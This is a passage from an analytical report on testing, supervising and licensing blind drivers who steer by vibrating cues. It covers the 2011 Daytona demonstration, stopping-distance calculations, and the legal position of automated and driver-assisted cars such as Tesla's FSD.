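| Different smoothing or look-ahead | Take a short drive to check timing |
| New cue thresholds or new gloves | Repeat the steering tests |
| New stop signal | Train again, then repeat the full stop test |

Even an improvement to the system can disrupt a driver's steering. Suppose an update removes the 225 milliseconds that smoothing adds to each steering cue but leaves the look-ahead at 700 milliseconds. At 25 miles per hour, every turn would begin about 2.5 meters too soon.

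After a software update, engineers could check whether a driver needs a retest by running the old and new software on recordings from the driver's original test. If both versions give identical cues throughout, the driver would not have noticed the update. But the comparison is valid only up to the first cue that differs, because the driver would have steered differently after that and the recording would no longer match what the sensors would have detected.

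D'Angio's adaptive program is harder to certify because it retrains its model of the driver during every drive. The cues a driver used to pass the test on Monday may have changed by Friday, even without a software update. One solution is to limit how much the program may change the cues from those used in the test, and to require a retest when it reaches that limit.

Diabetes, a common cause of blindness, can also damage the nerves that carry touch, usually starting in the feet but sometimes reaching the hands. A driver with diabetes might slowly lose the ability to tell which finger a vibration is on. A quick check before each drive that the driver can identify every motor's vibration would catch this sooner than a test every few years.

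### What should count as a pass

One possible pass mark is the standard of a newly qualified sighted driver. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, but countries license them anyway. It seems unfair to hold a blind person to a higher standard on their first day, such as by requiring 299 emergency stops, which sighted learners do not have to make. However, examiners know from long experience that most sighted novices improve after the test, and there is no such record for people who steer by touch.

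A blind user's steering has to be compared with that of sighted people who can see the road. Sucu and Folmer had six blind and six sighted people steer by touch alone around a simulated oval at 50 kilometers per hour, with the screen turned away. The two groups did not differ significantly, and both strayed about 1 meter from the middle of the track. But six sighted drivers who could see the screen strayed only 0.63 meters. An average car centered in an average US lane has about 0.93 meters to spare on each side, so people steering by touch would often have crossed the line.

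Another candidate is the average driver. The argument is that other road users should be no worse off when a blind person is driving, but nobody can show this for an individual. Americans drive roughly half a million miles for every crash the police record, so proving with 95% confidence that one driver is no worse would take about 1.5 million miles without a crash, or 125 years at 12,000 miles a year.

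An average across all drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a competent, attentive driver is a better model. Under recommendations that the UK government published ahead of its Automated Vehicles Act, someone who has just taken over from the automation would be judged against a similar standard, that of a "competent and careful driver". An examiner could estimate that standard by having experienced drivers complete the same course by sight, then compare their lane position, clearance and stopping distance with the user's.

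The strictest standard would require the user to drive as safely as the same car driving itself. People outside the car gain nothing from having a human carry out the computer's instructions, so they might reasonably object to any added risk. But as automated cars improve, this standard would disqualify most sighted drivers too. The comparison is more useful for measuring how much error the human adds.

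For a closed course, the novice's standard is enough, because the people at risk have volunteered. On public roads, the competent driver's standard seems right, because strangers bear the risk whoever is driving. The result could also be a set of limits rather than a pass or fail. For example, a driver who is reliable at 15 miles per hour but not at 25 could drive at 15 on a course where that speed is safe.

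### Too strict or too lenient

A test can be unfair if it scores habits that matter only for sighted drivers, such as checking the mirrors. A larger obstacle is that AAMVA's guidelines for an ordinary road test require the applicant to perform the whole driving task, including watching for objects and events. Convenience features such as parking assistance must be off, while safety features such as lane departure warnings stay on. Vibrating gloves fit neither category. A driver who relies on cues would fail even without making a mistake, because the software detects the objects and events. The requirement makes sense for a license to drive any car, but not for permission to drive one specially equipped car.

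Deaf drivers may already face a version of this problem. Romero (2026), in *Federal waiver cleared her to drive*, reports on a deaf applicant who is suing the trucking company Schneider. She had a federal waiver but says the road test became the obstacle. This is only an allegation, but it illustrates how a practical test can exclude someone whom the medical rules allow to drive.

The vibrating cues in Sucu and Folmer's study made drivers weave gently around the middle of the track. An examiner could mistake this weaving for swerving, so the examiner should score it from the car's recorded position instead of by eye.

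Leniency is harder to notice than strictness. Examiners may mark generously because they admire a blind driver's courage, or credit the driver with foresight that came from the planner. The course may also be too easy because it is wide, dry and familiar. Trying the test on other people first can catch both problems. An item is probably too strict if many competent sighted drivers fail it while driving by sight, and it is too easy if people who have never worn the gloves can pass it.

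### Proposals to test the users of automated cars

Nobody seems to have proposed an official test for people who steer by cues. Current proposals concern people who ride in automated cars, take over from them or assist them remotely. For now, AAMVA advises against special license endorsements or restrictions for automated cars. It also says that passengers should need no license or training in Level 4 and 5 cars without a manual mode. In Washington, D.C., a revised bill dated November 9 would let the city require remote operators to hold a driver's license (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*).

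The UK government (2025) opened a call for evidence on December 4, 2025 that partly concerns the "user-in-charge", who sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving car and may have to take over. The government asks whether these users need specific training, what skills that training should teach, and how often they should train or take tests. Business Car reported that the government aims to have regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

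A user-in-charge must hold an ordinary driving license, so a blind person could not be one. The law behind the proposal requires takeover warnings that users with disabilities can perceive, but only for people who could legally take over.

The government asked whether the length of the takeover warning should vary with the person, a question especially relevant to drivers who rely on cues. The United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping gives everyone at least 10 seconds. A test that measured each person's slow responses could be used to set that time individually, as well as the look-ahead and top speed for someone steering by touch.

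## Supervised driving and the law

Even a blind driver who passes every test depends on software that may miss an obstacle. The first drives in a moving car therefore need a safety driver, a sighted person who can stop the car. Safety drivers usually sit in the car, but Mark Riccobono was alone in his when he drove at Daytona in 2011.

### The Daytona drive

The drive took place on January 29, before the Rolex 24 sports car race. In *Blind Driver*, Wunder (2011) recalls that Congressman John Mica drove the Ford onto the track and handed Riccobono the key. The public was in the stands, and the only traffic was a van that the team drove ahead of him.

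According to Virginia Tech (2011), Riccobono drove 1.5 miles in ten minutes and reached a top speed of 27 miles per hour. His average speed was 9 miles per hour if he never stopped. He drove along an 18-degree bank, through horseshoe bends and between barrels and poles. D'Angio, riding in the van, then dropped cardboard boxes into his path. Riccobono steered around them, passed the van, drove through a gap in a line of barrels and parked, having hit nothing during the drive.

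In *The Spirit of the Journey*, Riccobono (2011) says that besides following the gloves, he listened for the change in tire noise as the car neared an object, a technique he had learned from a blind cane instructor. He also says he ignored spectators who shouted false directions to shake his confidence. Nobody measured how much the sounds helped, so it is unclear how far he could have relied on them if the gloves had been wrong.

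The day before, Riccobono had driven his family around a speedway parking lot, with his wife beside him and their two children in the back. He called it a highlight of his life. A cautious supervisor would still have said no, because young children can't consent to riding in an experimental car.

### Who could stop the car

The Ford had several safety controls, and they did different things.

| Control | Where it was | What it did |
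|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | Center console | Braked fully; could also cut the engine |
| Two more stop buttons | Outside, on the rear doors | The same |
| Handheld transmitter | Up to 6 miles away, in line of sight | Stopped the car fully, or paused it with gentler braking |
| Monitoring software | On board | Paused or stopped the car after serious errors |
| Manual override | A console button, or shifting from Neutral to Drive | Switched off computer control of the steering and pedals |

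Manual override is useful when a sighted person is in the driver's seat and the computer is driving. With Riccobono alone in the car, it would have left all the driving to him. The buttons on the doors were no use while the car was moving. The remaining safeguards were the software, the handheld transmitter and the console button, which he could have pressed himself if he had known something was wrong.

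Virginia Tech confirms that someone could stop the car remotely. EAO, which made the stop switches, says that the transmitter let "safety operators" pause or disable the vehicle, and that an emergency stop system was critical during the demonstration. The trade publication EE World gives a similar account, but its article is about EAO's product, so it is not independent confirmation.

The published accounts don't identify who held the transmitter at Daytona or make clear whether anyone spoke to Riccobono during the drive. In a transcript from the television program MotorWeek, he says "Check check can you hear me?" before setting off, but he could have been testing either a radio link to the team or a microphone for the broadcast.

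### What the drive showed

The drive showed that a man with no useful sight could steer, accelerate and brake a full-size car through bends and around obstacles by following cues. Skeptics suggested that he had memorized the track. That he steered around the boxes is good evidence against this, but it is a weaker test of how he would cope with a surprise, since he knew the boxes were coming and D'Angio recalled "a large amount of practice runs".

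One clean run is also weak evidence of reliability. By the formula used earlier for stop signals, a single success is compatible with a 95% failure rate. His months of practice make such a high rate implausible, but there seems to be no published count of the practice runs that went wrong.

The track also had no pedestrians, oncoming cars or cross traffic. In *Promises Kept, New Promises Made*, Hong (2011) told the Federation's convention that the car could not detect traffic lights or read signs. Brown had reported that its cameras monitored both, but Hong ran the project and is the better authority. He promised that the car would stay off public roads until it was as safe as the cars sighted people drive. The Daytona drive fell far short of testing whether it was.

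### How much time a supervisor needs

A supervisor who brakes at every cue never finds out whether the user would have responded. One who waits has to leave room for two people's delays:

distance needed = speed × (user's slow response + supervisor's reaction + brake delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes that a slow response by the user takes 1.1 seconds. The supervisor needs another second to notice that nothing has happened and press the button, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act. The car then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared. The last column adds 0.4 seconds for a supervisor who watches by video: 0.3 for the picture to arrive and 0.1 for the stop command to reach the car. Real delays depend on the equipment and the network.

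| Speed | Supervisor in the car acts at once | Waits for the user first | Waits for the user, watching by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 11 m | 19 m | 21 m |
| 25 mph | 22 m | 35 m | 39 m |
| 30 mph | 29 m | 44 m | 49 m |

If a stop signal began when an obstacle appeared at the edge of the Ford's 30-meter map, a supervisor who waited for the user to brake at 25 miles per hour would stop the car 5 meters too late. Waiting is safe only up to about 22 miles per hour, and that limit is lower with any safety margin. At higher speeds, the supervisor has to spot the obstacle before the software does and decide in advance the point by which the user must start braking.

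One second is a fair assumption for someone alert with a hand on the button. A supervisor who took 2.72 seconds, the average in Zhang and colleagues' takeover studies, would need 54 meters at 25 miles per hour.

Steering errors can leave even less time. The earlier calculations allowed 2.6 seconds to correct the steering of a car leaving an 18-foot path at 5 degrees and 15 miles per hour, with 6 feet of spare pavement. The supervisor and the brakes need 1.2 of those seconds, which leaves the user 1.4 seconds. At 25 miles per hour the total is only 1 second, too short for the supervisor even without waiting for the user to respond. The software has to catch errors like that, or the supervisor has to act before the car reaches the edge.

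### What the supervisor should watch

The supervisor needs to see the road and know what the driver has been told to do. In the Ford, the red lights beside the glove motors showed a sighted observer what the driver had been told. Without them, a supervisor could not tell whether a driver was ignoring a cue or had never received it.

Watching a computer screen is a poor substitute for watching the road. The Ford's operators had a laptop that displayed system errors and the share of time the driver had spent inside the lane. But the car estimated its position partly by satellite, and a weak signal could put that estimate off by 2 meters. The software might then place the car in the middle of the lane when it was actually on the line, and the laptop would show no problem.

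It is therefore better to have two people, one who watches the road with a hand on the stop control and another who watches the screen. Neither should give the user directions. If the supervisor says "left a bit" and nobody writes it down, the run no longer shows what the user can do with the gloves.

The hardest part of supervising a blind driver is staying alert. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and also blamed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers. A blind driver's supervisor has more to do than someone watching a car drive itself, which may help them stay alert, but anyone's attention would wander after an hour in which the driver made no mistakes. Short sessions and a second observer are sensible precautions.

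### In the car or outside it

A safety driver in the passenger seat can feel a turn starting late and stop the car with a second brake pedal, without relying on a radio link. They can also grab the wheel, which may be better than stopping if the car is drifting toward a barrel. However, they share the danger, and some users will drive differently with an anxious person beside them.

At 25 miles per hour, the assumed video delay in remote supervision adds about 4 meters to the stopping distance. This is manageable if the delay is constant, but mobile networks sometimes freeze the picture for a second or more. The camera may also miss something a person in the car would see by turning their head. If the link fails, the car has to stop by itself. EAO describes the Ford's transmitter as fail-safe, which normally means losing the signal triggers a stop.

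A supervisor standing beside the track with a transmitter avoids the video delay but judges distance poorly. The Ford's transmitter worked from 6 miles away, yet few people could tell from even a quarter of a mile whether a car was about to clip a barrel. Following in another vehicle keeps the supervisor close. The Pentagon's robot-car races provide a precedent. *Safety Lessons Learned from the DARPA Grand Challenges* (McBride et al., 2008) was written in part by two volunteers who had inspected the robots for safety and ridden in chase vehicles there.

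The supervisor should be in the car for a first live drive. Moving them outside is a separate step that the user's record should justify.

### Making the drives harder

Riccobono recalls that one day in January, he and Anil Lewis told the engineers "it was time for them to get out of the car". The demonstration was only weeks away, and the Federation had already announced it to the press. The drivers may well have been ready, but a public date puts pressure on everyone to carry on, and the people involved disagreed about the risk. Lewis told Brown that a small accident might make the event more credible, while Hong wanted it to be perfect.

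Rules are easier to follow if the team writes them before anyone has a reason to bend them. These are suggestions, since there seems to be no published standard for supervising blind drivers:

1. Change one condition at a time, such as the speed, the layout, the weather or where the supervisor sits.
2. Before each change, require a fixed number of runs in which the supervisor did not have to step in. After 59 in a row, a rate of more than one intervention in 20 runs becomes implausible.
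3. Go back a step after any intervention that prevented a collision, and stay there until the team knows the cause.
4. Treat a software update that alters the cues as a new condition.
5. Let someone with no stake in the publicity cancel a drive.

The second rule takes almost ten hours to meet, at ten minutes for each of the 59 runs, and the count restarts with each new condition. A team could accept a weaker standard for a small change, such as a dry track becoming damp, but it should complete all 59 runs before removing the supervisor from the car.

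### When to stop, and what to write down

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The user misses a stop signal | Stops the car and ends driving for the day |
| The user turns the wrong way but corrects it within a second | Carries on and records it |
| The user keeps turning the wrong way for longer | Stops the car and repeats the section more slowly |
| A motor fails, the car loses its position or the radio link drops | Stops until an engineer has found the cause |
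| Anyone involved asks to stop | Stops without asking for a reason |

Under these rules, the team would have stopped the blind driver at Virginia International Raceway when he turned the wrong way for about two seconds. Stopping him would have interrupted a good lap, but the same mistake beside a wall could have caused a crash.

A stop is also safe only where nothing is coming from behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance on. Full braking suits an empty track, but on a public road the supervisor would need a way to get the car to the shoulder.

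The team should count a near miss whenever the supervisor steps in or the car comes within a foot of an obstacle or the edge of its lane. The lap at the raceway had two near misses by that standard, although the driver hit nothing. For each one, the team should record the speed, the cue, the user's response, when the supervisor acted, and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

Without this record, a good supervisor can make a poor driver look safe. Researchers who test people with eye disease on the road already count how often the instructor intervenes. One study in the review *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment* found that instructors intervened significantly more often with drivers who had intermediate macular degeneration than with drivers of the same age who didn't have the disease. The study found no such difference for drivers with early macular degeneration.

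### Eyesight and the driver's license

Licensing laws generally cover public roads, so Riccobono didn't need a license to drive on a private track. He would fail the eye test for a license to drive on public roads. Most US states require 20/40 acuity for an unrestricted license. British drivers must be able to read a license plate from 20 meters and have the equivalent of 20/40 vision, with a field of view at least 120 degrees wide.

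According to *Drivers with Low Vision* (Crudden, 2018), 42 US states allow people with low vision to drive with a bioptic telescope, though some issue only restricted licenses. Some states accept an acuity of 20/200, the threshold for legal blindness, through the ordinary lenses, so a legally blind person can hold a license there.

The rules are also inconsistent. According to EyeRounds, an ophthalmology website, the federal field-of-view standard for truck drivers, 70 degrees in each eye, is looser than many states' standard for passenger cars. But no state seems to waive the eye test for drivers who use a car that gives steering instructions.

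### Duties in a partly automated car

| Type of car | What the law expects of the person in the driver's seat | Can a blind person use it alone on public roads? |
|---|---|---|
| Driven on cues | Everything it expects of an ordinary driver | No |
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | Watch the road and remain the driver | No |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Hold a license and take over when asked | No |
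| Full automation with no driver (Level 4) | Nothing, as a passenger | Yes, where the law allows the service |

UN Regulation 171, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires cars with driver-assistance systems to check that the driver is still engaged and to warn them if not. In the United States, the duty to watch the road exists mostly because a person using Level 2 assistance is still legally driving.

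UN Regulation 157, the source of the 10-second takeover warning, covers Level 3 cars that keep their own lane on highways. It requires the car to confirm that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. A blind person could pass those checks, because they detect whether someone is awake, not whether they can see, but the licensing rules would still keep that person out of the driver's seat.

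Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out, after which the person is responsible as a driver. The Act also provides for journeys with no user-in-charge, where a licensed company oversees the car and everyone inside is a passenger. Before granting a permit for such a passenger service, the authorities must consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to serve disabled and older people.

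### Does a passenger need a license?

In the United States, whether a blind person can ride alone in a fully autonomous vehicle depends on the state. Florida stopped requiring a licensed human operator in these vehicles in 2019, and Texas had adopted a similar rule in 2017. A blind person can therefore ride alone in one in either state.

Congress has considered making this a national rule. The AV START Act, a 2017 Senate bill, would have stopped states from discriminating against disabled people when licensing users of highly automated vehicles, but it never became law. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, deals mainly with how manufacturers show that their cars are safe and how many exempt vehicles they may sell, and neither bill would allow a blind person to be licensed to steer.

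### Why a Tesla doesn't solve the problem

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, change lanes and make turns, so people who are losing their sight have a reason to want it. According to Electrek's *Tesla carelessly promotes ‘Full Self-Driving’ for driver losing his eyesight* (2026), a buyer named Ricky said in an interview that his ophthalmologist had recommended the software. He took a 90-minute test drive without touching the wheel, then bought a Cybertruck. Tesla's North American account reposted the interview. Landymore (2026), in *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas*, describes what appears to be the same man, aged 71, who says his eyes "are getting bad".

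Neither article establishes that he is legally blind. *How FSD Supervised Is Changing Driving for People with Disabilities*, a blog post from the Tesla accessory seller Basenor, says Tesla promoted the story of a driver with limited peripheral vision, but it doesn't establish that this driver is legally blind either. The man in Herring's report was close to the legal threshold but could check the road through his telescope. The most extreme case is a video from Texas. According to the entertainment site The Nerd Stash, it shows a blind grandmother in the driver's seat of a Tesla using the software, but a social media video is weak evidence of how much she could see. These cases suggest that the practice exists, but they can't show how common it is.

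The system is Level 2, so somebody has to notice its mistakes without being prompted. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's owner's manual requires drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, reports that US regulators opened an investigation after crashes in which Teslas using the software had run red lights. They initially identified six such crashes, four of them with injuries. A sighted supervisor could see the red light and brake, but a blind one would probably learn of the mistake from a horn or the collision.

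Brian White, an injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions, vision loss or memory problems make people "a poor backup for the software".

The software still needs supervision, even though most trips go well. Electrek accepts that it can sometimes drive a few thousand miles without a critical intervention. If it needed one every 2,000 miles, a person who drove 12,000 miles a year would face six. A blind driver might have no trouble for the first few months and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that nobody had to watch.

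The car cannot be relied on to detect the problem either. Its cabin camera monitors the driver's attention, but a driver whose eyes point at the road may not be able to see it. Even sighted people stop watching. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* includes an interview with a user of Tesla's more basic Autopilot who said he had gone 44 miles on the freeway without looking up. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old told the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode.

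Driver assistance may still help people who can see well enough to drive. The review *Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* suggests that collision and lane-departure warnings could help older drivers with impaired vision detect hazards. According to the review, the real-world benefits of more automated cars are not yet known.

### What blind people's organizations and safety bodies want

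The National Federation of the Blind now presents self-driving cars as a continuation of the Blind Driver Challenge. On its page *Blind Driver Challenge*, it calls for federal legislation, regulatory exemptions and designs that people can use without sight. The page lists the robotaxi company Cruise and an automakers' association among its supporters, so the Federation and the industry have some interests in common. Blind people have their own reasons to want these cars, so those shared interests don't make the Federation's argument wrong.

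Blind people disagree about who should drive. After Daytona, some wrote to Hong that they would rather have better public transportation and driverless cars than risk causing an accident. But Wunder quotes a Federation member who believed that blind people with enough timely information would make better decisions than any computer.

Safety bodies have concentrated on the human supervisor. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB urged manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged. This is compatible with what the Federation wants, because strict monitoring at Level 2 would keep blind people out of a supervising role they can't perform safely, and Level 4 doesn't require a human supervisor.

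It is harder to decide whether a Level 4 car should keep its steering wheel. Hong argued in 2011 that blind and sighted owners alike would sometimes want to switch to manual, for fun or because the computer couldn't handle a situation. But AAMVA advises that passengers should not need a license only in cars without a manual mode. Keeping a steering wheel for use on a closed course could therefore make it harder for a blind owner to ride alone on public roads. A lock that disables the manual controls on those roads could solve this, if the law treated a locked car as one without a manual mode.
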